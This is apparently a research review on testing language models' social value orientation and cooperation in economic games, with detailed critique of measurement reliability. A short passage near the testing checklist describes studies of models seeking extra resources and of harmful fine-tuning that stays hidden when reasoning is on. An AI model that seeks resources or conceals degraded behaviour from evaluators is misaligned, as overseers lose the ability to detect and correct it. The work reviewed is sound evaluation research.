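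One explanation is that the prompt gives the model a self to answer as. A model told it is a participant with earnings at stake answers as such a participant might, and the score describes that character. People's answers predict how they cooperate even when the points are hypothetical and worth nothing to them, but people know what it is like to give up money. A model could play a generous participant and still give little attention to other people's interests when doing a task.

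Another reply is to make the payoff real. In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) told four OpenAI models in December 2022 that each answer would determine how many tokens the researchers bought to use the models' services. They first checked whether the models would take tokens when nobody else was affected. Some prompts asked how many tokens to accept and others how many to refuse, so that a model that just repeats the largest number would not be mistaken for a greedy or self-denying one. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum in 92% of trials. The other three did so in less than 20%, so there is little reason to see their gifts as sacrifices.

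When text-davinci-003 could share its tokens, it gave away a median of 30%, close to the human average of 28%. It gave between 32% and 36% to other AI models, but 22% to the experimenter and 24% to charity.

Any SVO test for models would benefit from a check like this, since it shows whether a model treats more for itself as better. But it can't show that the model wants tokens. The money went to OpenAI, and a model might pick the larger number because that seems to be the expected answer. A test would be more convincing if it used something that models already avoid. The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* avoided tedious tasks, so researchers could ask a model to take on dull work to spare someone else.

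The objection is much weaker when a model acts on behalf of someone, because the "own payoff" is then the client's and the trade-off is real. But the weight w still doesn't distinguish indifference to the recipient from loyalty to the client. A model that advises giving nothing may care about the recipient but think its job is to serve the client.

People seem to expect fairness from a model in this position. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK how socially appropriate it was to split £10 in each of 11 ways. Half judged splits made by a person, and half judged splits made by a language model acting for a person. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm and not just their own opinion. Both groups rated the equal split the most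 appropriate.

But people rated every gift from £0 to £7 lower when it came from a model than when it came from a person, and the gaps were larger for splits that favoured the giver's side. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to a model that gave the full £10 as to a person who did. By these ratings, Llama 4 Scout's advice to give almost nothing would look bad and OLMo 2's advice to give half would look good. However, the ratings came from onlookers, and a client who lost £5 might disagree.

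### The early GPT studies

The first studies found GPT models to be about as generous as people, or more so. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, describe an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 played more fairly and cooperatively than people. They also describe one by Horton, who gave models instructions such as "You only care about fairness between players". Newer versions of GPT-3 followed these instructions, but older ones did not. Phelps and Russell themselves asked GPT-3.5 to play altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters. It did this to some extent, and better in a single dictator game than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

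In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding test. They asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points with another player 25 times, and changed what a point was worth to each player every time. They scored how closely the 25 choices matched those of someone with a single stable set of preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 and people averaged 0.967. GPT-3.5 put 51% of the weight on its own payoff, compared with 74% for people.

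Perfect consistency and equal weights could come from a very simple rule, such as always handing over 50 points. The estimates imply that GPT-3.5 went slightly beyond this rule by giving more points to whichever player could exchange them for more.

When the researchers quoted the same prices the other way round, as points per unit of payoff, the consistency score fell to 0.698, which means the choices no longer fitted any stable preference well. It fell less, to 0.871, when GPT-3.5 had to pick from 11 listed options instead of naming its own division. Wang and colleagues later found that switching from open answers to multiple choice changed the results of four newer models in about half of their games. The Slider Measure is a multiple-choice test and the dictator game usually isn't, so a model's results on the two may differ because of the format alone.

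Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the Slider Measure itself, but to test obedience. They told eight models to adopt altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive values and had them choose from the six lists. The score was 60 minus the distance in degrees between the model's SVO angle and the target angle for the assigned value: 57.15 for altruistic, 45 for prosocial, 0 for individualistic and −12.04 for competitive. GPT-4 complied best. Nearly all the models did well on prosocial values, and they generally complied less with selfish values than with generous ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages models from acting selfishly.

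There may be a simpler explanation. Consider a model that ignores its instructions and always makes the most equal choice, which gives an angle of 37.5 degrees:

| Assigned value | Target | Score for ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 45° | 52.5 |
| Altruistic | 57.15° | 40.4 |
| Individualistic | 0° | 22.5 |
| Competitive | −12.04° | 10.5 |

This model would appear to follow prosocial instructions well and competitive ones badly, even though it wasn't following instructions in either case. Safety training could still explain why its default is prosocial, but a high prosocial score on this measure isn't evidence that the model can adopt prosocial values on request.

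### Estimating a dislike of inequality

Most of the models in Cook and colleagues' study gave away something close to half. A fixed weight on the other person's payoff can't produce such splits, so the researchers used a formula based on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

value of giving away a share p = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the giver keeps. The second penalizes ending up ahead of the other player, and the third penalizes ending up behind. (Many economists use α and β the other way round.) With α = 0.3, keeping everything is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the giver keeps everything. With α = 0.8, keeping everything is worth only 0.2, so the giver splits equally. The giver's choice switches at α = 0.5. For any positive β, giving away more than half is worth less than an equal split.

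Models don't make the same offer every time, so the researchers added a noise parameter, λ, to the formula. Offers with a higher value are more likely, and a smaller λ makes the model more likely to choose the highest-value offer. They couldn't fit the formula to Gemma 3, whose offers never varied. After conversion from logarithms, α was between 1.5 and 3.7 for every other model except Llama 4 Maverick (0.17), and β was between 1.1 and 3.3. For people, they cite averages of 0.42 and 0.49 from a meta-study by Nunnari and Pozzi. They conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

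This conclusion holds for α. If a model's offers become more common as they approach half from below, its α must be above 0.5, which is higher than the human average. But the formula can't determine how large α and β are, because the predicted offers depend only on (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ, and many combinations of the three parameters give the same two ratios. OLMo 2's estimates are α = 3.7, β = 1.1 and λ = 0.37. The values α = 2.2, β = 0.36 and λ = 0.2 predict the same offers, and this β is below the human average. The dictator game therefore offers no good evidence that models mind being behind more than people do.

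The researchers then masked the game, meaning they described it as a different situation. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price. The discount corresponds to the gift, so a selfish trader should again offer nothing. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero, and other models' offers moved towards zero as the descriptions became more anonymous and abstract. The prompt asks what the trader should do, which may explain part of this change, since Llama 4 Scout's offers were already close to zero when it advised Player A in the ordinary game.

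### What an equal split could mean

Outside the masked games, the equal split is the most common result. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and repeated each one ten times. Most models' splits centred on 50/50, regardless of the system prompt, the amount or the unit of money. But a model might split equally because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, because it has learned that people should share equally in such games, or because the middle is a safe answer when nothing in the prompt favours either side.

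The models' explanations support the idea of a learned rule. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in an ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the offer is refused, but in this game Player A loses nothing if Player B refuses. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it defended its offer of nothing by writing "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Both models seem to have been repeating ideas about the more famous ultimatum game, though they drew opposite conclusions from them.

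There is also evidence that models favor the safe middle. Chen and colleagues note that "50-50 split" is a common phrase in writing about dividing things, and suggest that GPT-3.5 defaulted to it when the price format was unfamiliar. But an attraction to the middle doesn't explain all the results. Cook and colleagues included a game in which Player B chooses which share to take, so even a selfish player should divide the pot equally. Gemma 3 offered about half in that game and nothing in the dictator game, so it was responding to the rules.

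Uneven splits are a problem for all three explanations. When models in Einwiller and colleagues' experiments didn't split the money evenly, they mostly gave away more than half, which a dislike of inequality can't explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", and neither concern for the other player nor a norm of fairness would depend on the abbreviation.

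The Slider Measure can at least distinguish a preference for equality, which scores 37.5 degrees, from a preference for the middle of the list, which scores 22.9. If researchers publish the individual choices, readers can also use those to tell the two apart. For example, on the list that runs from (85, 15) to (100, 50), the most equal option is at the end rather than in the middle.

Concern for others is harder to distinguish from a fairness norm, because both lead to equal choices on all six lists. Masking should help, because a norm about sharing games should stop affecting choices when the task no longer looks like a sharing game. The Llama 4 models' offers fit that prediction. But a kind person wouldn't give an institutional buyer a discount for no reason either, so the currency version may have removed the reason to be generous along with the familiar wording. A better mask would keep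 a recipient whom a caring person would want to help and change only the features that make the game recognisable.

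## Whether the score repeats

An equal split, whatever the motive, is evidence of a lasting disposition only if the model makes the same choice again. Psychologists check this in people by giving them the same test twice. A language model can be checked in four ways, and it can pass one check and fail another.

| What the researcher changes | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt runs again | Two or more answers are almost equally likely |
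| The order or labels of the options | The choice depends on an option's position or label |
| The wording of the question | The choice depends on phrasing |
| The date, with the same model name | The company may have changed the model |

### The same prompt again

Models pass the first check most easily at a low temperature, but passing at that setting means little because a low temperature hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, points out that the setting that gives the most reliable scores may be the least representative of ordinary use.

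Repeats at a higher temperature are better evidence than repeats at temperature 0. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao asked models whether to give up one credit so that a partner would gain three. With no information about the partner, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave up the credit in all 24 trials at temperature 0 and all 24 at temperature 1. The temperature 0 results show only that giving was more likely than keeping, while those at temperature 1 suggest that the probability of giving was at least 88%, because a lower probability would produce 24 gifts in a row less than 5% of the time.

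A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and silent updates to the model among the causes. It also recommends that researchers account for caching, in which a company stores its work on a prompt and reuses it when the same prompt arrives. If the company stores whole answers, a researcher may count copies of one answer as separate answers.

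Consistency also depends on how the researcher accesses the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) repeated standard tests through the API, which programmers use, and through the ordinary chatbot. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, GPT-5.4 Thinking repeated its answers 95.9% of the time through the API but 77.5% in the chatbot. The gap was usually much smaller, and on one test Claude Haiku was slightly more consistent in the chatbot.

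These percentages aren't comparable with the human retest correlation of about 0.79 after a week, which shows that people mostly keep their rank relative to one another. If every model scored between 36 and 38 degrees on every test, each model's score would look very repeatable, but their ranks could change completely between tests.

### The same options in another order

Presenting options in both orders is standard practice, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), but some recent experiments don't do it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, always labelled the two options A and B and listed A first. It calls the effect of this an "unresolved robustness question".

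The main evidence on the Slider Measure comes from *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, by Saponara, Abels and colleagues. They tested four GPT models, two Qwen models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B, all with reasoning switched off. Each model took the test in four versions, which varied whether it chose for itself or predicted a participant's choice, and whether the nine options on each list appeared in standard or reverse order.

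On average, models had higher SVO angles when predicting than when choosing. The difference was small for most models, but with the options in the standard order, GPT-5.4 moved from self-interested to prosocial, crossing the boundary at 22.45 degrees. Its shift was at most about 29 degrees, because every average in the study lay between about 8 and 37 degrees. Even a shift that large might not reflect a large change in preferences, because a fairly small change in w can produce a big jump in the score on the six items.

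Saponara and colleagues conclude that the models' SVO scores are closer to profiles produced by the task than to stable human-like preferences. The gap between choosing and predicting is weak support for this, because the models answer a different question in each case. Reversing the lists is a fairer test, because it leaves the allocations unchanged.

Reversing the order of the options lowered the average SVO angle. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower with the reversed lists, while GPT-5.4 scored higher. Always choosing the first option, regardless of the payoffs, would lower the score from 30.5 to 14.7 degrees, so the average drop is consistent with a bias towards the first option. GPT-5.4's increase is consistent with a bias towards the last option, so no single correction for order would work for all eight models.

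Ties probably don't explain the falls, because an individualist who broke ties by position would score −7.8 degrees after a reversal, well below any average in the study.

A model may be responding to an option's number rather than its position. The prompt numbered the options from 1 to 9, so reversing a list also renumbered the allocations. A model that tends to choose the option numbered 1 would give the same answers as a model that tends to choose the first option. A researcher could distinguish the two by reversing the printed order while keeping each allocation's number the same.

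Averaging the two orders can hide the problem. A chooser who always takes the first option would get a combined score of 22.6 degrees, which is just inside the prosocial range and close to the average for American online workers. Researchers could detect the problem only from the 16-degree gap between the two orders, so they need to report the gap as well as the average.

The study's method uses only the five most likely tokens, so it assigns zero probability to an option that drops out of the top five after a reversal. It also treats the six items as independent and multiplies their probabilities. That is correct for six fresh conversations, but in a shared conversation each choice can influence the next, which could make the score vary more between runs than the method predicts.

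The same models behaved more consistently in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Swapping the labels of the two actions made little difference. However, several models took the money almost every time, and label bias is hard to detect when a model is nearly certain of its choice.

A model's answer to a moral question can depend on the question's format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas in more than 1.3 million trials. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it, and the order of "yes" and "no" varied. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. These biases mattered most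 when the model was nearly undecided. When it had a clear view, it gave much the same verdict in every format.

A small order effect can therefore mean that order has little influence on a model even in close calls, or only that the test contains no close calls for that model. The direction of the effect also varies. Both Gemini models favoured the first option with yes/no answers, and the Claude models with sizeable order effects favoured the last, but with other labels the same model could favour the opposite position.

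The models may still have had views despite the strong format effects. Huang also had them rate the actions on numerical scales and state their decisions in their own words, which a second model then classified. The two methods produced similar orderings of the dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. Letting models describe their preferred split in the Slider Measure, instead of choosing from a numbered list, might avoid much of the order effect.

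### The same question in other words

Rewording usually changes more answers than repetition does. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, gave eight models, all run at temperature 0, choices between pairs of values, such as security and benevolence, in fields including medicine and defence. Each choice came in five versions with the same values, field, severity and deadline, but the model wrote a new story for each.

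Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. When Lee repeated a sample of identical prompts three to four weeks later, 91.7% to 98.6% of the answers matched the originals. Lee concludes that the instability comes mostly from how the dilemma is framed and only slightly from chance.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because five answers have more opportunities to disagree than two. When five answers aren't unanimous, they split either four to one, in which case 60% of the pairs still agree, or three to two, in which case 40% do. Any two versions must therefore have agreed between 74% and 88% of the time. This is still lower than the retest figures, but the gap is much smaller.

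Lee also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in every case and takes this to confirm that the models have genuine preferences. But with only two options, at least three of five answers always agree, even if the model chooses at random.

The models also wrote their own stories, so two versions could differ in substance as well as wording, and a sensible decision-maker might favour security in one and benevolence in the other. The figures therefore probably overstate how much wording alone matters. Disagreement was most common when the two values were close together in the theory Lee used, which fits Huang's finding that format matters most when a model is nearly undecided.

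In tests of giving, some models are much more consistent than others. When Einwiller and colleagues tried their ten neutral wordings of the dictator game, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed very close to an equal split in all ten. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were much more erratic, and Gemini's splits changed with subtle differences in wording. All of these models are now old, so we can learn little from these results about any current model, but they do show that one model's stability isn't evidence that another model is stable.

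How well a score repeats also depends on the type of task. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording changed scores on a values questionnaire more than it changed decisions in concrete scenarios.

Testing more wordings of a question also adds less information than testing the same number of independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions, with six paraphrases of each, to test whether models seek extra resources for themselves. The 180 answers are not independent, because a model that answers one paraphrase selfishly will often answer the other five selfishly. If answers to paraphrases of the same question correlate at 0.5, the 180 answers carry only about as much information as 51 independent ones. Kaplan's error estimates therefore treat each question, with all its paraphrases, as one unit.

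### The same name, weeks later

In Wu and Xiao's study, the rate of giving to unknown partners rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days. Most of their conditions had only 24 decisions each, so the rate would vary somewhat by chance, but if the true rate were 0.6, the measured rate would usually fall between about 0.4 and 0.8. The company probably changed the model without changing its name.

Most of the experimental effects kept their direction. Models still gave less when told that their partner had refused to give in an earlier round, and the same report about somebody else still had no detectable effect. When the prompt said how many participants had complained about the partner, the total number of participants still made no detectable difference. However, a strong response to complaints expressed as percentages appeared in one version of a model but not in another.

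This suggests that a model's SVO angle on the Slider Measure could also change after an update, because the angle measures an overall level of generosity, as the giving rate does. A finding that a model gives less to known cheats may still hold after an update that changes its angle. But the evidence comes from one kind of giving game, and nobody has tracked a model's SVO angle in the same way.

Larger reversals can happen. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5 through the API, using long conversations that can encourage delusions. In August 2025, shortly after its release, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Two different teams ran the tests, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same period, which makes it less likely that a difference in methods caused the reversal.

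The best evidence on gradual change concerns political judgements. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot setups to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. Each setup received the full list twice a day for 30 days, in an order that changed daily.

| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
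| Same model, same prompt, same day | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Extra difference the next day, with a new order | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Further difference after 24 more days, leaving out Mistral | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Different models, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The order of the items probably caused most of the extra difference on the second day, since one more day of news can hardly change the verdict on an action from years ago. Waiting almost a month added no more difference than changing the order did. So for most setups, scores drifted slowly, and a model's scores stayed closer to its own earlier scores than to another model's.

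But three of the services changed abruptly while keeping their names. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date, wrote longer comments and rated hypothetical reforms as less contested. Mistral's chatbot became less confident and gave milder scores after an update to its interface, and stayed that way. Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal. Asking Opus 5 about its training data would not have revealed that change.

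Scores don't always drift. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model. But it also warns that evidence of reliability for one version doesn't carry over to the next.

### The minimum a tester should do

A researcher who wants to publish a model's SVO angle should do at least the following.

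- Give every list in both orders, and report the two scores separately as well as their average.
- Use several wordings that ask the same question. Five is a reasonable number, and someone other than the tested model should write them.
- Repeat each combination at the temperature that users will encounter, with caching of answers switched off.
- Record the exact model version, the date, the system prompt, the temperature and whether the researcher used the API or a chatbot. A dated version name is better than a general one, which the company can point at a new model.
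- Record the reasoning setting, and test with reasoning both on and off if possible.

Turning reasoning on can hide a change in a model's behavior. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Saponara and colleagues measured all their SVO scores with reasoning off, so the scores may not describe the same models with reasoning on.

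Kaplan also recommends first collecting two sets of answers from the same model under identical conditions and checking that the difference is close to zero. The researcher can then use the variation between runs to calculate how small a change the test could detect. Suppose a model's SVO angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees across runs. With 25 runs before an update and 25 after it, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 8 degrees. Detecting a change of 4 degrees would take about 100 runs before and 100 after. Researchers who report "no change" should also state how large a change they could have missed.

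Testing six items in two orders and five wordings, with ten repeats of each, takes only 600 short prompts per model. The result should include the spread across the ten combinations of order and wording, for example "31 degrees on average, ranging from 19 to 40". A model with that result has no settled category, because some of its scores are individualistic and others are prosocial.

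## Whether cooperation carries over between games

A model's score on one test may be repeatable but still not predict its behavior in other tests. If models have general prosocial dispositions, the ones that cooperate most in one game should also be among those that trust, share and contribute most in others. People show this pattern to some extent. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that earlier research found individuals have consistent tendencies across cooperation games.

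In a repeated game, a selfish player may cooperate now so that its partner will cooperate later. It has no such reason in a one-shot game or in the last round of a repeated one, so cooperation there is better evidence of concern for the partner.

### 25 models and 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on games ranging from prisoner's dilemmas to auctions. Most games lasted ten rounds, and each prompt stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters and shuffled their order, so a bias towards one position should roughly cancel out.

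A model's cooperation rate is its average over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and three others about sharing a resource, splitting a restaurant bill and avoiding a crowded bar. The table gives percentages for nine of the models, all from early 2026 or earlier.

| Model | Overall | Round 1 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 10 |
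|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 100 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
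| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The four top Anthropic models were within 2.5 points of one another, at one end of a range from 1.5% to 71.5%. Models differed far less in coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, so the low cooperators weren't simply bad at games.

In the trust games, Affonso scored each model from 0 to 1 on how readily it trusted its partner. GPT-5 Nano was again the lowest, at 0.03, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the highest, at 0.66, as expected if models have a general disposition. But Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated only 19.9% of the time, scored 0.59 for trust, slightly above the Anthropic average of 0.57.

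In the Nash demand game, a bargaining game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. When models played one another, both cooperative and uncooperative models claimed between 32% and 51% on average. Affonso concludes that cooperation and toughness in bargaining are separate traits. The game is a weak test of this, because a selfish player who expects its partner to claim half will claim half too. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41% while OpenAI's newest models claimed more, so there may be a small link between the two traits.

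The top models' cooperation rates probably reflect how they played the prisoner's dilemma more than any other game, because they faced 13 different opponents in that game but only a few in most others. Affonso also planned to repeat the games with different cover stories, goals and personality prompts, but did not run these versions at scale. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the same models would rank first if the games were described differently.

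### Who the opponents were

Sixteen of the models, mostly small ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials for each combination. The other nine, mostly top models, played only scripted opponents, once per combination. For example, one script always defects and another copies the model's last move.

Most of the models reciprocate, so a model's average cooperation rate depends heavily on its partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, while the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the small models, cooperated in only 50%. Combined with the two models' conditional rates, these figures imply that from the second round on, Opus cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 37%. With the same conditional rates but partners as cooperative as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated 51% of the time.

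Opponents may therefore account for up to 14 points of the 31-point gap. The true figure is probably lower, since some scripted partners cooperated with Opus only because it had cooperated with them. The rest of the gap supports Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative.

Differences between opponents can't explain the whole range of cooperation rates. In the first round, before any partner had moved, the four top Anthropic models always cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.4% of the time. Even among the nine models that played the same scripted opponents, rates ranged from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5%.

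*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partner's strategy also had a large effect in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. For Claude 3.5, a much older model, the partner's strategy accounted for 96% of the variation that the experiment's other factors left unexplained, compared with 18% for people.

Reciprocity like this doesn't fit the SVO formula if the weight w is fixed. In the standard version of Affonso's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner 0. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and adds 3 to the partner's score. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 and adds 4. Cooperation therefore helps a defector more and requires a smaller sacrifice, so a player with w = 0.5 who looked only at the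 current round would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Affonso knows of no strategy that would produce this pattern. Giving partners a fixed weight would explain the direction of the difference, but not such low rates. The Claude models cooperate more after cooperation, either because they give more weight to partners who have treated them well or to keep the partner cooperating.

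### The final round

The last round can help separate these two explanations. The partner can no longer reward or punish anything, so a player who only wants points should defect. Affonso reports that people cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but in no tenth rounds, while Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 57%. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, and that Gemini cooperated to build a reputation it could then exploit.

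Opus 4.6 probably kept rewarding cooperative partners to the end, rather than turning on some of them. At its usual conditional rates, it would have cooperated 57% of the time, as observed, if 59% of its partners had cooperated in the ninth round. That is plausible because its opponents included several habitual defectors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in the last round, although its overall rate was close to those of the other three models. A model's average may therefore not reflect how it treats a partner who can no longer reciprocate.

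The experiments by de Melo and colleagues support the contrast between companies' models. When partners played a generous strategy that always rewards cooperation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round, while GPT-5.2 never did.

A model may also cooperate in the last round because it ignores the round number. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but when it had one, they didn't cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6. Still, Affonso concedes that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply this kind of strategic reasoning to cooperation.

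Last-round defection can be misleading too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32% of final rounds. It seems to have learned that players defect at the end, and to have followed that pattern regardless of the payoffs.

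De Melo's team ran a similar check using a game in which cooperation always gave the higher payoff, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated almost uniformly. Because GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of the real dilemma, this is good evidence that it was responding to the payoffs. The evidence is weaker for Claude, which could have passed the check by cooperating whatever the payoffs were.

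In *CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), six recent models, including Gemini 3 models, defected throughout four one-shot dilemmas, where no later rounds could reward cooperation. The models were perfectly consistent across these games, which included a trust game and a public goods game. But the researchers had given them selfish goals, so the models may only have been following instructions, and the result doesn't show how they would play by default.

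### Companies and generations

Affonso reports opposite trends at OpenAI and Google, with cooperation falling across model generations at one company and rising at the other. The trends are less clear when the same figures are sorted by product line.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
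| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

The small models show the opposite trends. Among the larger models, GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less cooperative than its predecessor. A customer can't use either trend to predict how cooperative the next release will be.

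The changes are large, but Affonso overstates one of them. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini roughly doubles the defection rate, from 49.7% to 93.7%. Affonso writes that a company making this switch would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Affonso also calls the company that made a model the main predictor of its cooperation. In the published rates, company accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Most of the apparent company effect comes from Anthropic's four top models. Anthropic's two small models had cooperation rates of 39% to 40%, lower than those of GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which faced the same kinds of opponents.

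### The same model in different games

Testing directly whether cooperation carries over between games requires each model's results for each game. Li and Shirado provide these for eight models from 2024 and early 2025, with 100 one-shot trials per game. The models are listed in pairs, with the reasoning version second.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
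|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

Across the eight models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperation in the public goods game have a correlation of 0.99. Dictator giving correlates much less with either (0.35 and 0.46, respectively). Eight models in four related pairs are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is large. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its money as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. It may have been willing to share but expected its partner to defect, or it may have split the money equally by default and reasoned about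 the dilemma differently.

Even the strong link between the two dilemmas didn't appear in the smaller models that Bin Tareaf tested in August 2026. He had copies of 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, play one another. Among the 11 with complete results, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma correlated at −0.36 with first-round contributions to a public good. With so few models, this result is compatible with no correlation, but not with one close to 0.99.

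No single weight w on other players' points explains Qwen3-4B's choices in both games. It never cooperated in the dilemma, which used the same payoffs as Affonso's standard version. Since its partner was also defecting, cooperating would have lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the partner's by 4, so refusing implies a w below 0.25. In the public goods game, each point it contributed lowered its own score by 0.6 and raised the other three players' combined score by 1.2, so contributing implies a w above 0.5. Qwen3-4B contributed everything it had, even in the last round, when the others could no longer reciprocate.

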